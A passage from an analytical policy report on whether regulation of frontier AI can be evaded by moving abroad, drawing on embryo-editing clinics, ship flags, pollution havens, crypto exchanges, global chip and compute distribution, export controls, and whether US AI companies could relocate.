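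The case shows that the second premise can fail for reasons that have little to do with law. It doesn't prove that bans work without a treaty, because it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the laws and how much from the lack of demand. Embryo editing for enhancement would be a harder test, since more people might want it.

### Paid treatments and special zones

Patients seeking unproven stem-cell treatments travel to clinics that are already abroad. A regulator at home can warn patients and act against advertising or recruitment in its own territory, but it has no power over a foreign clinic that does no business there. The patient bears most of the risk, and doctors at home may have to treat any complications.

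The most effective response has to come from the country where the clinic operates. In September 2025, China issued national rules for clinical research on new biomedical technologies and for their use in patients. According to Zhong Lun's *Regulatory Compliance*, the rules took effect in May 2026 and cover stem-cell therapy and gene editing. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that the health regulator drafted further rules in April to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment. China tightened its rules after a looser period, as it had with embryo editing.

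A government can also be strict in general and lenient in one place. The Chinese law firm Han Kun describes a pilot zone in which China tested the clinical use of new biomedical technologies before the national rules took effect. Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras, has a reputation for loose regulation of clinical studies. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder Chase Denecke suggested in a podcast that the company was considering gene-editing trials on adults there. Gene therapy in an adult normally changes cells that the patient does not pass on, so the risk is narrower than with an embryo. But zones like these increase the number of authorities that can approve a procedure, so n in the previous section's calculations should count every zone that can set its own rules, even if its country is already on the list.

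Companies also move conventional drug research abroad. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a report by the US House Appropriations Committee, which worries that companies increasingly run early trials in China and Australia. The committee wants the FDA to disregard data from Chinese sites when it decides whether a drug may enter early human trials. It also wants the FDA to consider a lighter procedure, closer to Australia's, at least for lower-risk drugs. The report does not have the force of law, but its proposals show that a strict country can respond to a more permissive one by refusing to recognise research done there or by deciding that its own rules are too strict.

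### From clinics to AI models

Some of this applies directly to AI. A developer can divide its work between countries as Zhang did, training a model in one and publishing it from another, and a law that covers only one of those acts still permits the other. A government can also be permissive by passing no law or by failing to oversee the field. The home country's power over people and companies is useful in both fields. It was the FDA's best leverage over Zhang, though it led to little more than a stern letter.

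Training a frontier model, however, is much harder to move to another country than a fertility treatment. Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could eventually cost a few thousand dollars. Training a leading AI model takes far more money than a clinic needs, as well as large numbers of chips. He Jiankui hid his project for more than two years, but a large data centre is difficult to conceal. Fewer countries could therefore serve as havens for training than the medical cases suggest.

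The medical comparison probably understates AI developers' motive to look for a permissive country. Fewer than a dozen American births a year give a company little reason to set up abroad, while a frontier model can have customers nearly everywhere. AI developers are also less likely to face the professional disapproval that surrounds heritable editing. Most scientific bodies agree that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but AI researchers are deeply divided about the danger of frontier models, and the leading companies are building them openly.

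A hosted model is more like a clinic, because its developer can still turn people away. But its customers do not have to travel, and the risk falls on different people. A patient who goes to Guadalajara accepts a risk mainly for herself and her child, whereas the criminal who used Heron endangered strangers in a Castrian hospital.

Medical procedures are a poor comparison for published model weights, because a clinic treats only the people who come to it, while a published file can reach everyone. A law passed late can therefore do less about weights. China created its new offence about two years after the gene-edited twins were born, and in that time the number of edited children rose from two to perhaps three. If a dangerous model were published, anybody who wanted a copy would have one within two years.

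The best argument for permissive countries is that other countries can learn from what they try without sharing the risk, but this depends on being able to keep the trial small and stop it. Newcastle provided such evidence by treating a small number of patients, each with the regulator's approval, and it could have stopped at any time if the babies had been ill. A government could similarly license a hosted model for a few users and withdraw it if something went wrong, but it cannot do this with published weights.

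## Do firms in other industries move to where the rules are loosest?

How often companies move to escape regulation depends heavily on the industry. Shipowners do it routinely, but stricter environmental rules barely affect where most manufacturers operate. Cryptocurrency exchanges have readily moved offshore, though US prosecutors have prosecuted some of the people who ran them.

### Ships

Every merchant ship has to register in one country, called the flag state, which is legally responsible for basic safety and crew standards on board. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country other than the owner's. Owners choose one for cheap registration, low or zero taxes and freedom to hire a crew of any nationality. In effect, they change the ship's home country without moving anything. The country earns fees, sometimes from a registry with offices elsewhere. ITF's *Flags of Convenience*, a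 campaign page by the International Transport Workers' Federation, counts 48 such registries in 2025.

Open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, hold a large share of the world fleet. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from the UN's trade body, the world's ships could carry 2.5 billion tons at the start of 2026, and about 45% of that capacity was registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Greek owners have the largest fleet of any country, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag. European owners control about 36% of the world fleet, but only 16% of it flies a European flag.

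In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre (2006) found that shipping standards raced to the middle rather than sinking to those of the laxest registry. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat by opening second registers with lighter rules. ITF's list of flags of convenience, *Current registries listed as FOCs*, includes the French and German international registers alongside Liberia and the Bahamas.

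Part of the upward pressure came from port-state control, in which the countries where ships call inspect foreign ships and detain the dangerous ones. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates this work for 27 active members, all European except Canada. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans from the region's ports in 2025. The Paris MoU also places flags on a White, Grey or Black List based on their detentions over three years. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List, so a registry with a bad record is less attractive to shipowners.

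The three biggest open registries are all on the White List. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained Liberian ships in 4.4% of inspections and Marshall Islands ships in 3.2%, compared with 3.0% for Belgian ships. The rate was 32% for Cameroon and 29% for Tanzania.

Panama has given up some business to keep its standing. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that Panama, then on the Grey List, had set age limits for ships and removed those belonging to the "shadow fleet", which helps sanctioned countries export oil. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* describes how Panama returned to the White List by screening new registrations more tightly and checking high-risk ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. Its registry lost about 5% of its tonnage in the process.

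Unions also put pressure on shipowners. The International Transport Workers' Federation had wage and employment agreements covering more than 14,000 ships under flags of convenience in 2025, and its inspectors recovered over $45 million in unpaid wages.

These methods restored only part of the standards, and only for ships that need the ports. Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without calling at their ports, and of ships with false flags and fraudulent certificates. Its detention rate is also well above its pre-pandemic level. The worst registries still find customers. Inspectors for Tokyo MOU, the equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific, detained Gambian-flagged ships in 19 of 56 inspections, according to its *Flag Performance List* (2026).

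### Factories

Economists have spent decades testing the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that strict environmental rules push polluting production into countries with lax ones. They usually find a small average effect. In a presentation on carbon policy, Dechezlepretre (2020) attributed 1% to 3% of the change in manufacturing employment, trade and investment over twenty years to stricter environmental policies.

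An average can hide a few industries that respond strongly. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) compared each industry's spending on pollution control with its net imports (imports minus exports, as a share of the industry's shipments) for 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. If a regulation drives production abroad, net imports should rise. Across all industries and trading partners, a 10% increase in this spending went with an increase in net imports of about 0.4%, too small to distinguish from chance. For trade with countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, the increase was about 2%.

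The same study then examined three things that make an industry "footloose", or easy to move: low transport costs for its product, little money tied up in buildings, and little advantage from being near similar firms. In an industry that was hard to move on all three measures, a 10% increase in pollution costs again went with a 0.4% rise in net imports. In one that was easy to move on all three, the rise was 3.2%. The money tied up in buildings explained most of the difference. A paper mill, for example, is much more expensive to abandon and rebuild than a book publisher's premises.

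More recent research on foreign investment finds a similar pattern, though studies disagree somewhat about the average effect. *Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026) covers nearly 80,000 cross-border investments in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018. Stricter environmental rules had no significant effect on investment overall. But when rich countries tightened their rules, their investment in polluting industries shifted towards poorer countries. In clean industries, companies building new plants were more likely to choose countries with strict rules.

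Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, did find an overall effect, with more investment going to countries with weaker rules, especially emerging economies. The two studies may disagree because they measured strictness differently. Carril-Caccia and colleagues used a survey of business executives, while Chiappini and Gerard built an index from countries' climate laws, treaties and emissions. In Chiappini and Gerard's data, investors responded more to the rules a country had adopted than to how well it enforced them.

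*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) traces the clearest case of displacement, which is in battery recycling. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, while Mexico kept its limit unchanged. Lead levels near the affected American plants fell by about 44%. American exports of used batteries to Mexico, which had been flat, quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% in the previous five years. The share of babies born underweight within two miles of those plants rose by about two percentage points, from 9.5%.

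One available destination was enough for some battery recycling to shift abroad. International rules on hazardous waste allowed American companies to send used batteries only to Canada or Mexico. The American recyclers did not have to move, because Mexico already had plants that could take the extra batteries, just as a permissive country may already have its own AI developers. The American rule did protect Americans, since most of the displaced lead stayed near the Mexican plants, whereas a ban on an AI model whose effects cross borders would not give the same protection.

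### Cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange has no factory to leave behind if it moves, and its customers can reach it from almost anywhere. FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the Bahamas passed a law to license such businesses. Its main exchange officially did not accept Americans, and a separate US company served them. FTX was once the second-largest exchange in the world, according to AP (2026), but it collapsed in November 2022.

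Bahamian police arrested FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in December 2022 at the request of the United States, and he was in New York before the end of the year. A jury there convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. He stole $8 billion from customers, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) reports that he had applied for a presidential pardon a few days earlier.

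The headquarters in the Bahamas therefore gave Bankman-Fried very little protection, partly because the Bahamas quickly chose to cooperate with the United States. Extradition was also easier because treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and fraud is a crime nearly everywhere. A developer who trains a model in a country that allows it has committed no crime there, so that country may have no legal basis for extraditing the developer.

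Binance, an even larger exchange, declined for years to name a headquarters. In 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking money laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Prosecutors could bring the case wherever the company was based because it had served American customers. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, travelled to the United States to plead guilty and served four months in prison, then received a presidential pardon in 2025. A country's power over an offshore firm therefore depends partly on whether its government remains willing to use that power.

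### What predicts a move

How easily a firm can move is the best-supported factor. A shipowner can change a ship's flag without moving the ship, and American companies can reincorporate in another state almost as easily. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* cites Tesla and SpaceX, which moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas. It also predicts that AI will make companies more mobile, because AI agents can switch data centres more easily than employees can emigrate. That is plausible, but a company still needs owners, managers and access to large markets.

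Ederington and colleagues tested whether companies are more likely to move when regulation makes up a larger share of their costs. They found no evidence of this, apparently because the industries with the highest pollution costs are also among the hardest to move. Their result is weak evidence about bans, however, because pollution control cost the average industry in their data about 1% of what it spent on materials, whereas a ban stops the whole activity, which is also why a fertility clinic may go abroad for a single forbidden procedure.

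Customers who stay behind can hold a company back, but only if it needs permission to serve them. Cement makers stay near their customers because cement is expensive to transport. Shipowners can register their ships anywhere and keep their customers, but the ships must still enter the customers' ports, where inspectors can check them. The last factor is whether the country they left can still punish the company or its people, as the United States did with FTX.

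Applied to frontier AI, these factors give a different answer for each act. The ratings below are judgements by analogy with the other industries.

| Factor | Training | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | High, but lower if the developer can rent enough chips abroad | Moderate | Almost nothing |
| Share of cost due to regulation | Small for testing and paperwork; a ban stops everything | Moderate if the developer must also monitor users | Small for testing; a duty to control later use amounts to a ban |
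| Hold through customers | Indirect, through later sales of the model | Strong | Weak |
| Reach of the old country | Strong while the company or its staff remain | Strong while they remain, and it can stop the service | Can punish the developer, but cannot recall the file |

Training a model is closest to the paper mill, because the data centre is expensive and the work takes long enough for the company's original country to find out and act against it. Ordinary safety rules are unlikely to justify a move, because testing a model costs little compared with developing it. A ban, or a long delay while competitors continue, could justify one. The comparison is weaker if the developer rents chips abroad, because it then doesn't have to build its own data centre.

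A hosted service is more like a ship. The developer can run it from a country with loose rules but still needs access to customers in strict countries, which can refuse the service much as a port refuses a ship. Experience with port-state control suggests that the power to refuse access can keep standards well above the minimum among developers that depend on strict markets. Port inspectors cannot check ships that never enter their ports, and strict countries similarly have much less influence over services that never seek customers there.

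Publishing a model's weights is as cheap as changing a ship's flag, and unlike a ship, the weights don't have to pass through a port where a strict country could inspect them. People can download them without paying the developer, so a strict country has no sales to block, although it may be able to threaten the developer's other business. It can also prosecute the developer if it can arrest the people responsible, and the prospect of prison might deter some of them from publishing the weights. But an arrest after the upload would come too late to stop the weights from spreading, just as the arrest in the FTX case came after the customers' money had gone.

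## In how many countries could a frontier model be trained?

At the end of 2026, probably only the United States and China could train a frontier model with chips that their own companies control. Some other countries have suitable data centres or are building them, but American companies own much of the equipment, and the US government can usually block further shipments. The premise that many governments could each permit a frontier training run is therefore weak, and with so few governments able to do so, the chance that one permits a dangerous run is much lower. But training a model with any given dangerous capability gets cheaper each year, so the number of countries that can do it keeps rising.

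### What a training run needs

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Running at 40% of top speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 100,000 H100s would do about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a reference wiki, estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so the largest runs are probably bigger now.

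A developer with 10,000 H100s could do the same number of calculations in 1,000 days, but by then its competitors would be several generations ahead. This is why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, writes that frontier training requires tens of thousands of chips.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Built entirely from Nvidia's B300 chips, each about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, it would need about 450,000 of them. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $18 billion. They would draw a little under a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A single training run doesn't need the whole site, but a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

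A rich government could find $18 billion. Getting the chips is harder because demand continues to outstrip supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026). The government would be competing with the largest cloud companies, which Graylin and Rosenwasser expect to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure this year (*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026).

Staff are scarce too, but they can move. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. A country with money and chips could probably recruit a team, but even a good team could not train a frontier model without chips.

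### Which countries have the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American lead is growing, and the US share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are slower.

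All other countries combined have about 18% of the compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so these countries would have about 3 million between them. That would be enough for thirty simultaneous runs of the size above if the chips were in large clusters that governments could direct. But the chips are scattered over many countries, and foreign companies own a large part of them. Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

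*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. It also cautions that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems from abroad. Training itself is even more concentrated than the chips. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

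China is well behind the United States in the size of individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the equipment inside the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the campus at $6.4 billion.

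At the same 40% of top speed, Horinger could do about 2.8 × 10^26 calculations in 100 days, enough for China to train a model on the scale of the largest runs of 2025 at a single site. To match the largest American sites, Chinese developers would have to link several data centres or rent chips abroad. Outsiders may also have missed some Chinese sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information is public.

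### Who makes the chips

Making an AI chip starts with design, in which a company decides how to arrange billions of transistors. American companies dominate this step. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Huawei is the main Chinese designer.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, nearly always in Taiwan. Export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, limit China's best chipmaker, SMIC, to older machines. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's and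 does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. 何 reports that almost all advanced AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan, which helped Epoch AI track them through customs records.

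China is trying to do every step at home, but Huawei still depends heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, and much of its stockpile of these parts is now gone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

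A few governments can use export controls to influence training in countries where they have no other authority. The Netherlands can refuse a licence for a lithography machine, and South Korea and Taiwan can restrict exports of memory and finished chips. The United States has the widest reach, because it also applies its export rules to many chips made abroad with American software or equipment. A permissive country cannot easily turn to China instead. Huawei has shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

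China has some leverage of its own. Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. The United States also depends on Taiwanese factories. But all this leverage applies mainly to new chips, because a government that loses its suppliers can keep using the chips it has until they wear out or become too slow to compete.

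### What American export rules allow

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced caps on chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration dropped the caps before companies had to comply. If the caps had stayed in place, the US government would have had direct influence over how many countries could become able to train frontier models.

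The US has since loosened its chip export rules for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider licences case by case for chips up to that level. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to one million chips, more compute than Huawei will produce this year. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that exporting three million chips would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

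But Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s, to create demand for domestic chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, pending China's approval to import them.

Smugglers have brought other chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics suggest that some may have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports growing interest among US policymakers in technical ways to verify a chip's location. Verifying location would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips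 that are legally in another country.

Smuggling on this scale helped a country that already had large developers, plenty of power and its own chip industry. A small country with none of these would find it much harder to assemble 100,000 chips in one building through smuggling.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the most obvious candidates to become capable countries, because they have money, energy and governments that want AI data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate its first gigawatt. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at least as much compute as Horinger has.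 War has since made the region riskier to build in. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

If an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates are the host country and the United States is the company's home country. The Emirates can forbid a training run, cut off the power or take over the building. The United States can order the company to stop the run, and it can refuse licences for more chips. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control.

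A training run in the UAE would normally need the consent of both the US and Emirati governments. If the US government allowed the run, the developer could usually do it in the United States anyway, so Emirati permission would seldom decide whether it happened. The exception would be a US ban that covered only domestic training, like the narrower version of Arden's ban. US companies could then avoid it by using their Gulf data centres.

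The United States has less control over chips that G42 or Humain owns than over those that an American company such as Oracle owns. It can attach conditions to the export licence and threaten to withhold the next shipment, but it cannot give orders to a Gulf company as easily. A Gulf government that was willing to lose future supplies could ignore the conditions, or even seize an American data centre. It would then have a large cluster for a few years, without Nvidia's support or a reliable source of spare parts. That might be long enough to train a dangerous model, since a single training run takes only months.

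### The same capability gets cheaper

The chip supply chain limits who can train the newest models, but the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls every year as researchers find more efficient methods. EA Crux Project cites an Epoch AI estimate that, for language models, this compute halves every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer needs about 65% less compute each year for the same result.

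Suppose a dangerous capability first becomes possible at the end of 2026, with a training run that takes 80,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The United States and China could both do this run. Suppose also that the best-equipped third country has 10,000 H100-equivalents that it can use without anyone's approval. That is an eighth of what it needs, so the requirement must halve three times. At eight months per halving, that takes two years.

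The third country will probably buy more chips in the meantime. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the third country's compute grows at the same rate, the wait falls to 11 months:

| Time for the required compute to halve | Wait if the third country buys no more chips | Wait if its compute grows 3.3 times a year |
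|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| 14 months | 42 months | 14 months |

Even in the slowest case, a third country gains the capability after three and a half years. Some real countries start closer to it than the imaginary one. Germany's JUPITER, a supercomputer for scientific research, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. If the German government gave the whole machine to a single training run, it could reach the level in about 14 months without buying anything. More countries would follow the first few. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of large data centre projects outside the United States, Europe and China.

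These countries still would not be training frontier models, because the leaders' training runs grow fourfold to fivefold each year. The number of countries at the frontier could stay at two while the number able to build a model as dangerous as today's best rises to ten or more.

The eight-month figure may not hold for the next few years. It comes from language models released up to 2023 and reflects the best methods known, which leading companies now often keep secret. A third country might have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. But a country can skip most of the training by adapting a published model. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Emirates' K2-Think builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also argue that chip controls pushed China to develop cheaper models, which would make the required compute fall faster for everyone.

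## Can a frontier AI developer leave a country whose rules it dislikes?

A leading American developer probably could not leave the United States if the president wanted to keep it there. It could more easily train a model abroad or stop selling in a foreign market, and its staff can resign and work elsewhere. China has shown that a government can interfere with a company even after it has left.

"Leaving" can mean four moves, and each frees a developer from different rules. Moving the headquarters changes the company's home country, but the old country's rules for data centres and sales still apply if the company keeps either there. Moving a training run changes only the host country. Staff can move without the company, taking their skills but not the weights or the chips. A company can also withdraw a product from a market. It needs no permission to do so, but it loses the revenue and must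 still follow its home country's rules.

### How the US government could stop a company from leaving

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, considered in 2026 the hardest kind of departure, in which a company tries to escape the US government's control entirely, perhaps because of strict safety rules or because the government is abusing its power. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, out of the country. It would also have to give up American cloud providers, because the government could order them to cut it off.

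The first obstacle is moving the chips. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. Taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it, and according to Redwood, the president can change the list of controlled items at will. Smuggling would not help much, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while Redwood estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions, from a small number of data centres that the government can easily watch.

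The second obstacle is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects that the loss of control over frontier AI would qualify. This would be an obstacle even for a company that left all its chips behind, because it could hardly set up abroad without paying someone there. Banks, cloud providers, shipping companies and advisers that helped it would risk prosecution too.

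Neither measure needs a vote in Congress, whereas a president generally needs Congress's consent to seize private property. Redwood therefore thinks the government would find it much easier to keep an AI company in the country than to nationalise it.

IEEPA gives the president a weaker legal basis for blocking transfers of model weights than for blocking chip exports. The Act does not let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that model weights are information. Redwood does address another legal setback, a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs, but considers it a different matter because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions.

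A desperate company might abandon its American assets and start again abroad. It would lose its US investors and bank accounts, and any international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to avoid it, so even paying salaries would be difficult. It could not easily replace its chips, because the US government could threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software. If it secretly took its weights, it would have trouble explaining how it had produced a highly capable model without a long training run. Redwood doubts that the company could compete with those that stayed using only what its employees remembered, unless it was already extremely far ahead.

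Redwood concludes that American developers cannot credibly use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation.

### Would a president use these powers?

Several commenters on the post doubted that the government would be so strict. One asked how the argument fitted with chip sales to China and the data centres that American companies were already building in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than the post assumed, but replied that chip exports are different because the profits from Nvidia's sales stay in the United States and officials can defend the sales as a way to make other countries depend on American technology. Officials can also tighten the rules later, whereas they would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

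The author's reply is persuasive about the headquarters of an existing company but less so about training runs. A company that trains in Abu Dhabi still pays its profits to Americans and spreads American technology, so the government's reasons for allowing chip exports apply to it fairly well.

Another commenter pointed out that a developer could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. Redwood wouldn't count this as an escape, since the US government could still cut off its access. But the developer may want to avoid only one law, and if that law applied only to companies based in the United States, moving its headquarters might be enough. Congress could prevent this by writing the law to cover all training in American data centres and all sales to American customers.

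Other commenters questioned whether a company would have anywhere to go. One argued that only the United States, China, the European Union and countries that depend on one of them are rich enough to host a frontier developer. The author thought Canada or Saudi Arabia might become realistic options for a company that could find the money. The money would be hard to find. According to figures a commenter cited from Crunchbase, a business database, venture capital investment in 2025 was $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

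Redwood also expects the US to block moves to allied countries, perhaps by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying it particular services. It cites as precedents American pressure on foreign banks to disclose US citizens' accounts, threats meant to make allies enforce chip restrictions against China, and sanctions that forced European companies to stop trading with Iran. These show that the US is willing to pressure its allies, but none involved an American company moving its headquarters to an allied country. A president might tolerate such a move if the ally promised to apply similar export rules.

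All these powers belong to the federal executive, so a state government can't use them to keep a company from moving to another state. Congress can't use them either if it passes a strict law and the president would rather let companies avoid it. Redwood's argument shows that the US government could stop its developers from leaving, but whether it does depends on who is president at the time.

### New companies and gradual moves

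A new company founded abroad would not need to move a headquarters or export chips from the United States. As a commenter noted, former Meta and Google DeepMind employees founded the French company Mistral, and the US government did not object. The Redwood author agreed that American staff can probably work abroad, including for foreign companies, but not take intellectual property, money or enough chips with them. A new company would so start far behind. The United States could also limit its funding. Redwood notes that presidents have already used IEEPA to restrict American investment in foreign chips.

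Starting behind matters less if the concern is dangerous models rather than who leads the industry, because any given capability gets cheaper to train each year. Redwood's argument is about companies that want to stay at the frontier, so it has little bearing on those that trail the leaders.

Existing companies can also shift abroad gradually by putting more of each year's new data centres in other countries. A discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, lists several motives that have little to do with safety rules. Construction may be faster abroad, and a company may want to depend less on one country's politics or avoid local opposition to data centres. Spreading sites across countries is viable only if it does not slow the company down.

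Redwood predicts a substantial backlash against even a gradual departure. That seems less certain than a backlash against a sudden one, because each new data centre abroad can look like ordinary business. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. An American company that expanded abroad gradually would still be subject to American law, but more host countries would have a say over training, and the company would have fewer assets in the United States if it later decided to leave.

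*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the opposite prediction about investment in general, arguing that investors prefer regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. This may be true of some rules. But large, rich markets attract investment for many reasons and also tend to have more regulation, so investment in them is weak evidence that regulation attracts it. It is even weaker evidence about how investors would react to a ban.

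### Threats to leave

AI companies have warned several times that regulation could drive them or their staff away. These warnings concerned different kinds of moves, and none led to a well-documented departure by a frontier developer.

In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. OpenAI was based in San Francisco, so leaving would have meant withdrawing its product from the EU market. Within days, Altman said it had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, after many changes to the draft, and OpenAI kept its European customers. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

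The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024 was mostly about where companies would keep their headquarters and staff. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, among other duties. OpenAI warned the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. To avoid the bill's requirements, a company would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices there.

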